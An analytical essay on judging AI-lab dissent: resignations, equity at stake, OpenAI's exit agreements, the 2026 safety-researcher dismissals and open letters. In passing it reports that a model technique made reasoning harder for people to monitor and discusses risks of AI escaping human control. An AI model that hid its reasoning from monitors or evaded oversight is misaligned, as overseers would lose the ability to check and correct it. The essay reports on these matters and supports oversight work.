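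Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if one of its rivals suffers. But he also criticised OpenAI, and its culture more harshly than Anthropic's, which was against his own financial interest. In November Zvi, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. None of his Anthropic shares had vested, so the pledge presumably concerns his OpenAI shares. If he honours the pledge, he will have given up much more than he had in September and removed the remaining financial motive. How much more depends on which shares he donates, and when.

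Coxon chose to join Anthropic, worked there, and then changed his mind about whether any company could do the job safely, so he was probably not a committed dissenter. But he was already concerned about safety before he changed his mind, and the events he cited as the final push were largely public. An outsider who had already read about the attacks should therefore move only a little further towards Coxon's view of the danger, even if they are sure he holds it.

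### What Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks added

Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, that more senior employees are generally more concerned, and that many staff desperately want to slow down.

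Their replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people inside the companies believe. Both had direct access to colleagues' opinions and used their own names, and neither was a former employee with a grievance. Marks's remark about seniority is particularly useful because a survey could check it.

But agreeing with Coxon on this point probably carried little risk. Dario Amodei and other Anthropic executives had repeatedly warned in public about uncontrolled AI, so an employee who did the same was not defying the company. A similar post from a senior employee of a company that denies the danger would have been stronger evidence.

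The agreement was also narrower than some headlines suggested. TheWrap wrote that Marks had confirmed that Coxon's posts were true. Nolan wrote, more accurately, that Marks and Hubinger had confirmed some of Coxon's assertions. Neither said that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger said he thought it was trying its best. In a follow-up quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Hubinger cited Anthropic's Risk Report for his view that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

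Hubinger and Coxon made slightly different claims even about the danger itself. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a little over three years away. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, so someone could hold his view and still think extinction before 2030 very unlikely.

People outside Anthropic also give figures of about 10%. Nolan compared the figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate may therefore rest mostly on arguments that people outside Anthropic have also heard. There is also a selection effect, because people who already fear AI are more likely to work on making it safe. Marks, for example, said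 that he works on safety research in the hope of reducing the chance of extinction.

Hubinger's most informative statement was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Few people are better placed to know this, and the admission does not flatter his employer. Anthropic could refute it by producing the plan. But the same might be true of every developer, in which case it would be strong evidence about the state of the science but would not help much in judging whether Anthropic is more or less careful than its competitors.

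### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he made a claim that reporters could later check. Leike was the company's head of alignment and co-led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. His co-lead, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left at the same time.

His statement contained three kinds of claim. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*), which is a judgement of culture. He had also been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership (Fortune, 2025), but that by itself shows only that the two sides wanted different things. His complaint that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power was an undisclosed fact, and he easily passes the access test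 because the head of a research team knows what it asks for and what it gets.

The complaint mattered because in 2023 OpenAI had pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it then had. Leike gave no figure. Soon after he left, the press reported that the team had never received the promised share. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

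These percentages depend on the total they are measured against. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in mid-2023, it promised the team 20. If the company's total had grown to 200 units a year later, 20 units would still have fulfilled the promise but would have been only 10% of the new total. Such growth could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. For 20 units to be 2% of the total, OpenAI's computing power would have to have grown tenfold by the time Leike left, less than a year after the promise. If the team got 1%, it would have to have grown twentyfold.

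An investigator would still want to know exactly what OpenAI had promised and by when, since a company might intend to supply most of the computing power in later years, as a project grows. The investigator would also want to see the team's requests for computing power, the managers' answers and the logs of what the team used. The press accounts may be less independent than they look, since different journalists could have spoken to the same few former employees.

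In the remarks to the New Yorker that Tech Brew quoted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". In those remarks he gave no competing figure and did not address the promise. A company could publish the share of its computing power that one team received without revealing the total, which it may have commercial reasons to hide.

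The reporting supports Leike on this point, though without published records it does not prove him right. It also supports something more specific than his general remark about products. If OpenAI gave the team a tenth of what it had promised, outsiders have a reason to ask for records the next time it pledges resources to safety, but they can't conclude that a particular model was dangerous.

Coxon's resignation gives outsiders less to verify than Leike's, though its subject may well be more important. Usage logs could quickly settle Leike's claim about how much computing power his team received, but no document Anthropic has could settle whether AI will escape human control by 2030, the subject of Coxon's most serious claims.

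### Four other departures in 2026

The same sorting helps with people whose statements the press often lists together. Mrinank Sharma, who joined Anthropic in 2023 after a doctorate at Oxford, led its Safeguards Research Team, whose work included preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism. In February 2026 he published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". He planned to return to Britain and write poetry. Novruz (2026), in *‘World is in peril’*, noted that Sharma suggested he had faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, without giving specific details.

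Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same month. She objected to the social and psychological effects of AI products and to OpenAI's interest in advertising, according to *AI Safety Researcher Quits Anthropic, Warns "World Is in Peril"*, Shafaqna's summary of a BBC report on both departures.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework (its policy on dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

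Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team working on internal research infrastructure, and left in about August 2026. He published his reasons on 26 November in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which he updated on 1 December.

| Person | Claim | Kind | Does it rest on public facts? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | People at Anthropic face pressure to set aside what matters most | Judgement of culture | No, but he gave no examples | A named decision, and accounts from others who took part |
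| Sharma | The world is in peril from several connected crises | Forecast | Yes | Later events, over many years |
| Hitzig | OpenAI's products and advertising may harm users | Forecast and policy disagreement | Largely | Research on users; OpenAI's rules for advertisements |
| Robinson | OpenAI hurries from launch to launch without enough care | Judgement of culture | Partly; he cited incidents that OpenAI had disclosed | Dates of test results, reviews and releases |
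| Robinson | Developers need new science before they build much more capable systems | Policy disagreement | Yes | Research results can inform it but not settle it |
| Zarkesh | Anthropic weakened safety policies because of competition | Undisclosed fact about motives | The changes are public; the reasons are not fully public | Minutes and messages from the time of the decisions |
| Zarkesh | Anthropic sets a very high bar for any decision that might make it fall behind | Judgement of culture | Partly | Proposals that managers rejected, and why |

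Sharma's case shows that a resignation letter can be hard to assess even when its writer had good access. He ran a team that studied serious misuse, so he might have known a great deal that outsiders did not. But he named no event, so there is no specific claim to check, and his references to wider crises make it unclear how much of his alarm came from Anthropic. According to Shafaqna, he praised the company's mission and said that commercial and strategic pressures made it hard for people in the industry to act consistently on their values. A board member would have reason to invite him to talk, since the letter itself is a poor basis for a conclusion about any one model.

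Hitzig's objection is easier to assess from outside because people who had never worked at OpenAI could read about its plans for advertising and agree or disagree with her. Without private information, such as an internal study in which advertisements changed how users behaved, readers should judge her case by its arguments, as they would an outsider's.

Robinson's judgement of culture deserves more weight than the other three. He saw a dozen launches, so he is less likely than someone who worked on only one to have mistaken a bad month for a habit. Writing the safety reports would also have shown him when test results arrived and what the company chose to publish. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quoted his view that OpenAI's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He may, however, hold stricter standards than his colleagues.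 He compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, where regulators require far more testing before use.

He did not allege that any of the 12 reports was false. He had an obvious reason not to, since he led the writing and the accusation would have fallen partly on him. An investigator could ask for the drafts and final versions of each report, and for the number of days between the last test result and the launch. The records would support him if that gap shrank from launch to launch while the models became more capable, and would count against him if it stayed the same or grew.

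OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The pauses, some of which are public knowledge, are evidence that the company does not always rush. But Robinson had complained about the normal pace of launches, and the reply does not cover how long the reviews take or whether staff consider them adequate. OpenAI also said it was expanding its work with external evaluators, who could in principle help answer those questions.

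Zarkesh's letter relies mostly on facts that anyone can look up. He cited Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions, and its reversal of a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store business customers' data. As an insider, he adds the explanation that a sincere belief in Anthropic's superior motives made it easier to compromise in order to keep the company ahead. He could observe how managers argued in the meetings he attended, but a research infrastructure lead may not have been present when executives settled these two policies.

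Zarkesh published his letter about three months after he left, and said that his doubts had grown much stronger since leaving, during hundreds of conversations with staff at other developers, AI safety researchers and journalists. To that extent, his conviction is not evidence of what he saw at Anthropic. He also discussed OpenAI's recent publication of data on how well its models predict text, and Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, both of which he knew about as an outsider. Leaving may still have helped him understand what he had already seen. He said that he had not recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he was out.

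His broadest claim, that Anthropic has sped up the AI race, is about cause and effect across the whole industry, so it does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. No employee of one company can see what the others would have done without Anthropic. Zarkesh may know how Anthropic's managers expected competitors to react, but someone at OpenAI or Google would know better how those companies did react.

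### Ordinary turnover and personal disputes

People leave every employer, and some of them might complain whatever the company did. In August 2024, Fortune named eight researchers who had left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. The departures were worth reporting, but a list of names doesn't show how many people the company would have lost anyway. Staff often follow a manager who leaves, and AI researchers are in great demand.

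An observer needs the usual rate of departures to answer the sceptic. Zarkesh wrote that not many people leave Anthropic, and Reporter.gr called Coxon one of the first to leave it over AI safety. These remarks make the departures from Anthropic more notable, but neither gives a rate. A useful retention figure would cover comparable staff at several developers over the same period and separate dismissals from resignations. Online career profiles can help outsiders estimate how long people stay, but they rarely show why they left.

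With such figures the calculation would be simple. Imagine a careful company with 100 safety researchers, of whom 15 leave in a normal year, and suppose that one in ten of those who leave publishes a complaint about safety. Each researcher then has a 1.5% chance of leaving with a public complaint in a given year. The probability that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

An observer should therefore expect a single complaint in a year even if nothing is wrong, but the probability of five or more is only about 2%. That calculation assumes people decide independently. If a frightening public event or a colleague's popular post prompts several of them at once, a cluster of five becomes much more likely at a careful company, and so is weaker evidence against it.

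Timing can also make unrelated resignations look connected. Robert O'Callahan left Google DeepMind in late September 2026, a few weeks after Coxon's post, and criticised the pursuit of superintelligence as irresponsible. But Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reported that he had chosen the date long before, to fit a backpacking trip with friends, and that he said it had nothing to do with the other resignations. O'Callahan worked on tools for designing computer chips. He objected to his team's goal of making AI cheaper and faster, and said it was practically impossible to move to a project at Google that did not accelerate AI. His objection appears sincere, but it concerned his own work, so counting him as another witness to unsafe practices would misread him.

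The same article named five other people who had left Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over what it called similar safety concerns. Sharma was one of them, although he had given no specific reason involving Anthropic's practices. An observer should apply the five steps to each person on such a list and count only those who make the same claim from their own knowledge.

The sceptic's other explanation is a personal quarrel. This is a serious objection when the person is judging the company's culture, because someone who has fallen out with a manager may come to see the whole company in a bad light, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened. Long service and agreement from colleagues in other teams reduce the problem. The objection is weaker against a policy disagreement, where readers can assess the argument themselves, and weakest against a factual claim that can be checked.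 Leike clearly had a dispute with OpenAI's leadership, which may explain why he left and why he complained in public, but it has no bearing on how much computing power his team received.

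## Working out what dissent costs and what it earns

An observer needs to estimate a critic's net loss, which is everything the person expected to lose by speaking out minus everything they expected to gain. News reports often give only one figure, such as the value of the shares the critic lost. With an estimate of the net loss, the observer can ask whether it would have deterred a colleague in the same position who had nothing to report.

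### Drawing up the account

| Item | What to find out | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | The next vesting date, and whether a new employer will make up the loss | Counting years of pay for work the person will no longer do |
| Vested shares | Whether the company can cancel them or block their sale | Assuming that they are safe |
| Salary | How long the person expects to be without work | Assuming a long gap when rivals are hiring |
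| Legal exposure | What the person signed on joining and on leaving | Confusing a duty to keep secrets with a ban on criticism |
| Visa | Whether the right to stay in the country depends on the employer | Leaving it out because it is rarely public |
| References and friendships | Whether the person will need the same managers and colleagues again | Ignoring them because they have no price |
| Influence inside the company | What the person could still have changed by staying | Counting it for someone whom managers already ignored |
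| Attention and political standing | Whether the person wants an audience or a public role | Treating unexpected fame as the motive |
| New jobs and grants | When talks about them began | Treating every later job as a reward |

Shares are usually the largest cost of dissent. Business Insider noted that tech workers often accept a lower salary in return for equity, which can make up most of their pay. But the full value of unvested shares can exaggerate what someone loses by leaving. Suppose an engineer expects shares worth $400,000 a year for the next three years and leaves for a rival that pays just as much. The engineer gives up $1.2 million on paper but loses almost nothing, because either job would have required three more years of work. Jacob Coxon's loss was more real, since he had already worked four of the six months that Anthropic required.

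The same sum deters some people more than others. A rich co-founder can give up $1 million without much discomfort, while a new graduate who supports a family may be unable to risk a tenth of that. The loss as a share of the person's wealth is therefore a better measure of the sacrifice than the dollar amount, though outsiders seldom know that share.

Some risks of dissent don't appear in any contract. A company can become less willing to work with a critic's new employer, or make life harder for the critic's friends who stayed. A researcher who now evaluates AI models may keep quiet to look neutral. People who think they can make a developer safer from the inside give up that chance when they leave, and that may matter more to them than the money.

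Gains count only if the person could foresee them. Coxon could have expected some attention, but could hardly have expected more than 100 million views. A job that a critic takes a year later may have nothing to do with the dissent, but a critic who already has an offer on the day of the resignation gives up much less by leaving.

Relief of conscience is a gain too, but an observer shouldn't subtract it from the cost. Someone who has watched managers bury a failed test may feel great relief at speaking out, and a colleague who has seen nothing will usually feel less. An observer who subtracted the relief would ignore that difference, conclude that speaking is cheap for anyone with a troubled conscience, and end up discounting the best witnesses. (Committed dissenters are an exception, because they feel the same relief whatever they have seen.)

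### The same warning before and after a vesting date

Suppose an employee holds shares worth $600,000 that all vest on 1 June, and is considering resigning and publicly warning about a new model. The table compares resigning on 31 May with resigning on 2 June. In both cases the developer plans to release the model the next day, so the employee cannot wait. All the figures are invented.

| Item | 31 May | 2 June |
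|---|---|---|
| Shares lost | $600,000 | $0 |
| Four months without pay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Legal advice and risk | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| References, friendships and influence, at the employee's own valuation | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Expected gain from attention and job offers | −$80,000 | −$80,000 |
| Net cost | $720,000 | $120,000 |

Now imagine 1,000 employees in this position whose developers have hidden a failed safety test, and 1,000 whose developers have hidden nothing. Some people in both groups worry about AI, but more of those in the first group would give up a large sum to warn the public. Assume that the following numbers would do it:

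| | 31 May | 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Would speak, if the developer hid a failed test | 60 | 300 |
| Would speak, if the developer hid nothing | 5 | 100 |
| Likelihood ratio of speaking | 12 | 3 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.94 | 0.78 |

An observer who starts with a 20% probability that the developer hid a failed test should raise it to 75% after a resignation on 31 May, but only to 43% after one on 2 June, even if the employee published the same words. The later resignation is weaker evidence because a tenth of employees with nothing to report would have spoken on 2 June, while almost none would have on 31 May.

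But the vesting date also keeps people who do have evidence from speaking. Of the 300 employees at the first group of developers who would speak on 2 June, 240 would stay quiet on 31 May. If ten employees saw the failed test and decided independently, the probability that at least one of them would warn the public is about 97% on 2 June and 46% on 31 May. So an observer who hears nothing before a large vesting date learns very little.

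Most employees who can wait for a vesting date before resigning will do so, whatever they know. Resigning shortly after one is no reason to doubt someone's sincerity, although it is weaker evidence than a resignation that cost them more. Someone who resigns just before a vesting date, when waiting would have done no harm, may be indifferent to money or may have wanted to prove a point.

Many employees never reach a point where speaking out would cost them little, because companies tend to grant new shares before the old ones have vested. A rising valuation also increases the cost, though no one intends it to. If the share price doubles, the $600,000 in the example becomes $1.2 million, and fewer people with real evidence will give it up.

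Axios contrasted Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". If their stock had vested, leaving cost them less and is weaker evidence of how strongly they felt. But people with years of service have usually seen more, so their accounts may be more informative.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's staff faced this kind of pressure even over vested shares, which ought to be safe from it because they belong to the employee. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company's exit documents contained a non-disparagement agreement that forbade former employees to criticise it for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions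 of dollars, according to a passage from Vox that the programmer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog.

Sam Altman replied on X the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

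A few days later Vox published a second story, based on company documents. It quoted a message to staff from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. According to the copy that North County Cruisers reposted, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox had obtained documents signed by Altman and Kwon. One termination letter stated plainly that departing employees with vested shares had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep those shares. Gizmodo noted that some people had only a week to choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise.

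Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to read the terms, but it doesn't prove that he read them. In 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a court declaration, accusing Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). A false declaration can have legal consequences, so the accusation is stronger evidence than one made without that risk. However, Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, when he made it.

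OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May 2024. It told former employees that it would not cancel vested shares whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. The ban remained for those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted an apology from Kwon for the distress the company had caused.

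### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, had left in April, before any of this became public, because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. In an online forum discussion that simeon_c started, Kokotajlo said he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, but had taken on no new obligations when he left.

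Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up came to at least about 85% of his family's net worth. When a reader asked whether that net worth included the equity, he confirmed that it did, though he said the shares were hard to value. By his estimate, the family would keep at most about $15 of every $100 it had. If the net worth had excluded the equity, giving up $85 for every $100 kept would have been a loss of 46% of the family's total wealth.

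Kokotajlo could weigh a few gains against this loss. One participant in the discussion argued that people who had signed non-disparagement agreements with AI developers should not hold leadership posts in AI safety, so refusing to sign kept a possible career open. Simeon_c suggested that funders should repay part of the loss. Both suggestions came after Kokotajlo had decided, and he could hardly have counted on them to make up for losing most of his family's wealth.

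His refusal is thus strong evidence of how much he valued being able to criticise OpenAI, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had done anything in particular, because he wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. But someone confident that the company would behave well would have had little reason to give up so much to stay free to criticise it. In a New York Times interview in June, quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI.

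Kokotajlo may never have lost his vested equity, and he kept it if OpenAI honored its promise of 23 May. Futurism observed that OpenAI's claim never to have cancelled anyone's vested equity seemed to contradict his account, but both can be true if the company threatened to cancel shares and never did. Keeping the equity wouldn't make his refusal to sign weaker evidence, because he had to decide in April, when he stood to lose it under the documents. Someone who refused a month after the reversal would have risked much less, so observers could have learned less from the refusal.

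### What earlier silence could show

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement made former employees' silence weaker evidence that the company was safe, which outsiders could easily have missed until the agreement became public in May 2024. Suppose that, without the agreement, 30% of former employees would have criticised OpenAI publicly if it had a serious safety problem and 10% if it did not. One person's silence would then multiply the odds of a problem by 0.78 (70% divided by 90%). If the agreement deterred nine in ten of these critics, only 3% and 1% would speak, and one person's silence would multiply the odds by 0.98 (97% divided by 99%).

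The difference grows quickly with the number of people. An outsider who didn't know about the agreement and treated 20 silent former employees as independent witnesses would divide the odds of a serious problem by about 150, when the correct figure would be about 1.5. Because the agreement was secret, the outsider had no way to notice the mistake.

The public record was also lopsided, because former staff could praise OpenAI safely but risked their savings by criticising it. Taken together, their public comments would have been more favourable than their opinions. Any shareholder who had signed the agreement and criticised the company anyway was taking a greater risk than readers realised.

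Silence didn't prove that anyone had something to hide, either. Some former employees had left before they owned any shares. Others later said that they had never thought about losing their equity, and that confidentiality or a wish to appear neutral had held them back more. After the reversal, some people OpenAI had released still hesitated to say so because they were unsure whether they could mention the old agreement. Silence after May 2024 therefore meant somewhat more than before, but less than headlines about the reversal implied.

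### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the inquiry. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Zvi documents in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that all three had publicly expressed alarm while working at OpenAI. Wang had signed the July petition for a slower pace, Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

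The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". According to The Wall Street Journal, the company began looking for the source within weeks, and its security staff asked several employees to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher METR had hired for the Hugging Face inquiry, had passed on the information, and that they wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

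A week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak and said the leak had harmed their work towards an agreement between developers to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full.

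| Question | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For putting safety first, or for working with outsiders; the stated reasons were pretexts | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; it was not for raising concerns |
| Did they share secrets? | No | It has not said publicly what they shared, or with whom |
| Were the rules clear? | No; the company was still writing policies during the Hugging Face investigation | Yes |
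| Was Signal a reason? | Korbak and Balesni say managers cited their disappearing messages | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| What about the executive's email? | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |
| Is there anything else? | They heard rumours about a board-level memo, which nobody had raised with them | There was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in the letter |

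OpenAI and the three outspoken safety researchers it dismissed agree on several points. The dismissals followed an investigation into the handling of information. Korbak and Balesni had dealt extensively with outside safety researchers as part of their work, and Wang had opened a message meant for an executive. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers say they received nothing in writing. Both sides also say that developers should keep models' reasoning open to monitoring and that OpenAI should work with external assessors.

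They dispute the motive and whether the conduct was serious enough to justify dismissal. There is also a narrower contradiction. Korbak said a manager told him he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. Notes from the exit meeting might settle that point.

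OpenAI's denial does little to help an outsider choose between the two accounts. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explained, a company that had retaliated against its critics would have strong reasons to deny it, so employees would hear the same denial either way. The lack of detail doesn't help much either, because OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, as many employers do.

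A single inquiry could have turned up different violations, so the different reasons given to the three don't prove retaliation, though they may look suspicious. Their outspokenness doesn't prove it either. Staff who work with outside auditors tend to care about safety and say so, and they have more chances to break a rule because they handle sensitive information under unclear rules. OpenAI also had reason to worry about secrecy. Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals came only weeks after an arrest over the alleged bugging of OpenAI's meeting rooms.

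Comparing the three with other staff would be more revealing. The Journal reported that the security team had questioned others too. Retaliation would be a considerably more likely explanation if colleagues who had used Signal in the same way, but had never criticised the company, kept their jobs with a warning, while OpenAI's account would look stronger if it had dismissed everyone who did the same thing. The safety bodies the researchers wrote to could ask to see the file and report a conclusion without publishing any secrets.

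The letter's most concrete information about the safety of OpenAI's models is in Korbak's short biography, which says he had worked on finding out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder for people to monitor. Outsiders can take this seriously without settling the employment dispute, because Pachocki had said publicly that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction".

### Why a dismissal is not a chosen signal

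Coxon chose to give up his shares, whereas OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. Their job losses don't show how strongly they held their views, because a company can dismiss mild critics too.

The researchers chose to speak while they were employees, but the significance of that choice depends on how much they expected to lose by it. Korbak believed that OpenAI allowed him to criticise it. If so, his posts seemed to carry little risk when he wrote them, even if they later contributed to his dismissal. The letter was also less of a sacrifice than a resignation, since the researchers had already lost their jobs and had an obvious interest in clearing their names. It still carried some risk, because OpenAI could have responded by publishing damaging evidence about them, and a person who knew of such evidence would have had reason to keep quiet.

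OpenAI was the one that chose to take a loss, by firing three experienced researchers at a time of intense public scrutiny. That suggests its managers thought they had a strong reason, but the reason could have been a serious breach or a wish to be rid of critics. Balesni raised a less sinister explanation on X, where he wrote that part of him hoped it was just a badly executed investigation, combined with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

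Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. The closest public parallel is the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's superalignment team, whom the company dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. At the same time, OpenAI dismissed Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to research on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what either man was supposed to have leaked.

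Both episodes involved safety researchers, contact with outsiders and an accusation that the public could not check. But two episodes in two and a half years are not enough to establish a pattern without figures for how many people OpenAI dismissed from other teams for leaks over the same period. The company was looking for leakers in general. By mid-January 2024 it was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

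### What colleagues now expect to pay

Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals can change how much its remaining staff expect to lose by speaking up. For example, an employee with $2 million in unvested shares may be deciding whether to tell an outside auditor about a worrying result. If they think the chance of dismissal is 1%, their expected loss of shares is $20,000. If the dismissals persuade them that it is 5%, the expected loss is $100,000. Uncertainty about which conversations break the rules is enough to have this effect, even if the employee doesn't believe that OpenAI retaliated, and a cautious person will then avoid some conversations that are allowed.

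Clear rules would reduce that fear even if nobody learned why the three had to leave. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI's assurance that it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes does not fully meet this request, because employees can't be sure that managers will believe a mistake was made in good faith.

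The evidence that staff are more afraid is weak. Korbak told the Journal that he was hearing this from former colleagues, but he has an interest in the claim, and those colleagues are probably his friends. Zvi noted that OpenAI's employees had not commented publicly on the dismissals. Their silence could reflect fear, agreement with the company, or ignorance of what had happened. An anonymous survey could measure the effect, especially if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October.

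The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI instead signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. But Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, pointed out that the assessors would get much less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September, and that OpenAI would limit whom they could talk to.

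The assessors' work may show whether the dismissals have made staff more guarded. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A frank employee could tell Apollo where to look, but one who remembers the October dismissals may answer only the questions Apollo asks.

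## Reading open letters and staff protests: who signed and who did not

Colleagues who sign a letter together each take less risk than a researcher who resigns alone to give a warning, because a company can dismiss one critic more easily than 500. One signature is therefore usually weaker evidence of conviction than one resignation, but a letter also shows how many people were willing to sign. That number is easy to misread because it depends on how many people had the chance to sign, who asked them, and how many would have signed any similar letter.

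### Whose signatures carry information

Political leaders looking at a crowd of demonstrators have a problem similar to that of someone reading an open letter. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) models people who each have some private information that bears on a policy. Protesting requires some sacrifice, and each person would benefit from a better policy even if they stayed at home. Lohmann showed that self-interested people may still protest, and that a leader can rationally take the size of the protest into account when deciding whether to change the policy.

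But the leader shouldn't count every protester, because some extremists protest regardless of what they know, to push the leader towards the decision they want. Other extremists always stay at home because they hope to benefit from the leader's ignorance. People who hardly care about the outcome don't protest either, so the leader doesn't learn what they know. The leader therefore subtracts the people who would have come anyway and learns from the moderates, who protest only if what they have seen is bad enough.

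At an AI developer, the extremists who always act are the committed dissenters. The extremists who don't act might include a manager who has seen a failed test but wants the release to go ahead. The apathetic might include an engineer who saw the same result but thinks it is somebody else's job.

Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees would sign any letter that called it unsafe. A letter with 60 signatures then includes 10 from more moderate employees, and a letter with 90 includes 40. The second letter has only 50% more signatures than the first, but four times as many informative ones. An observer who knows only that there are between 30 and 60 committed dissenters can learn much less from the shorter letter, because it might include 30 moderates or none.

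Outsiders can seldom count the committed dissenters, but they can ask about the list of names:

1. How many people could have signed?
2. Who organised the letter, and whom did they ask?
3. How senior are the signatories?
4. How many of them work on the matter in question?
5. Which of them would have signed in any case?
6. Who refused, and did they explain why?

Signers' seniority is useful because senior people see more and usually have more to lose, though they may also be presenting the company's position. The fifth question comes from Lohmann. A researcher who has warned about AI for ten years adds little by signing another warning, but it is more surprising when the head of a team that trains new models signs one.

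The absence of an opposing letter doesn't show that everyone else agrees with the signatories. Staff who want faster development seldom need to petition for it, because their employers already compete on speed.

### One voice among a thousand, and a thousand voices in one letter

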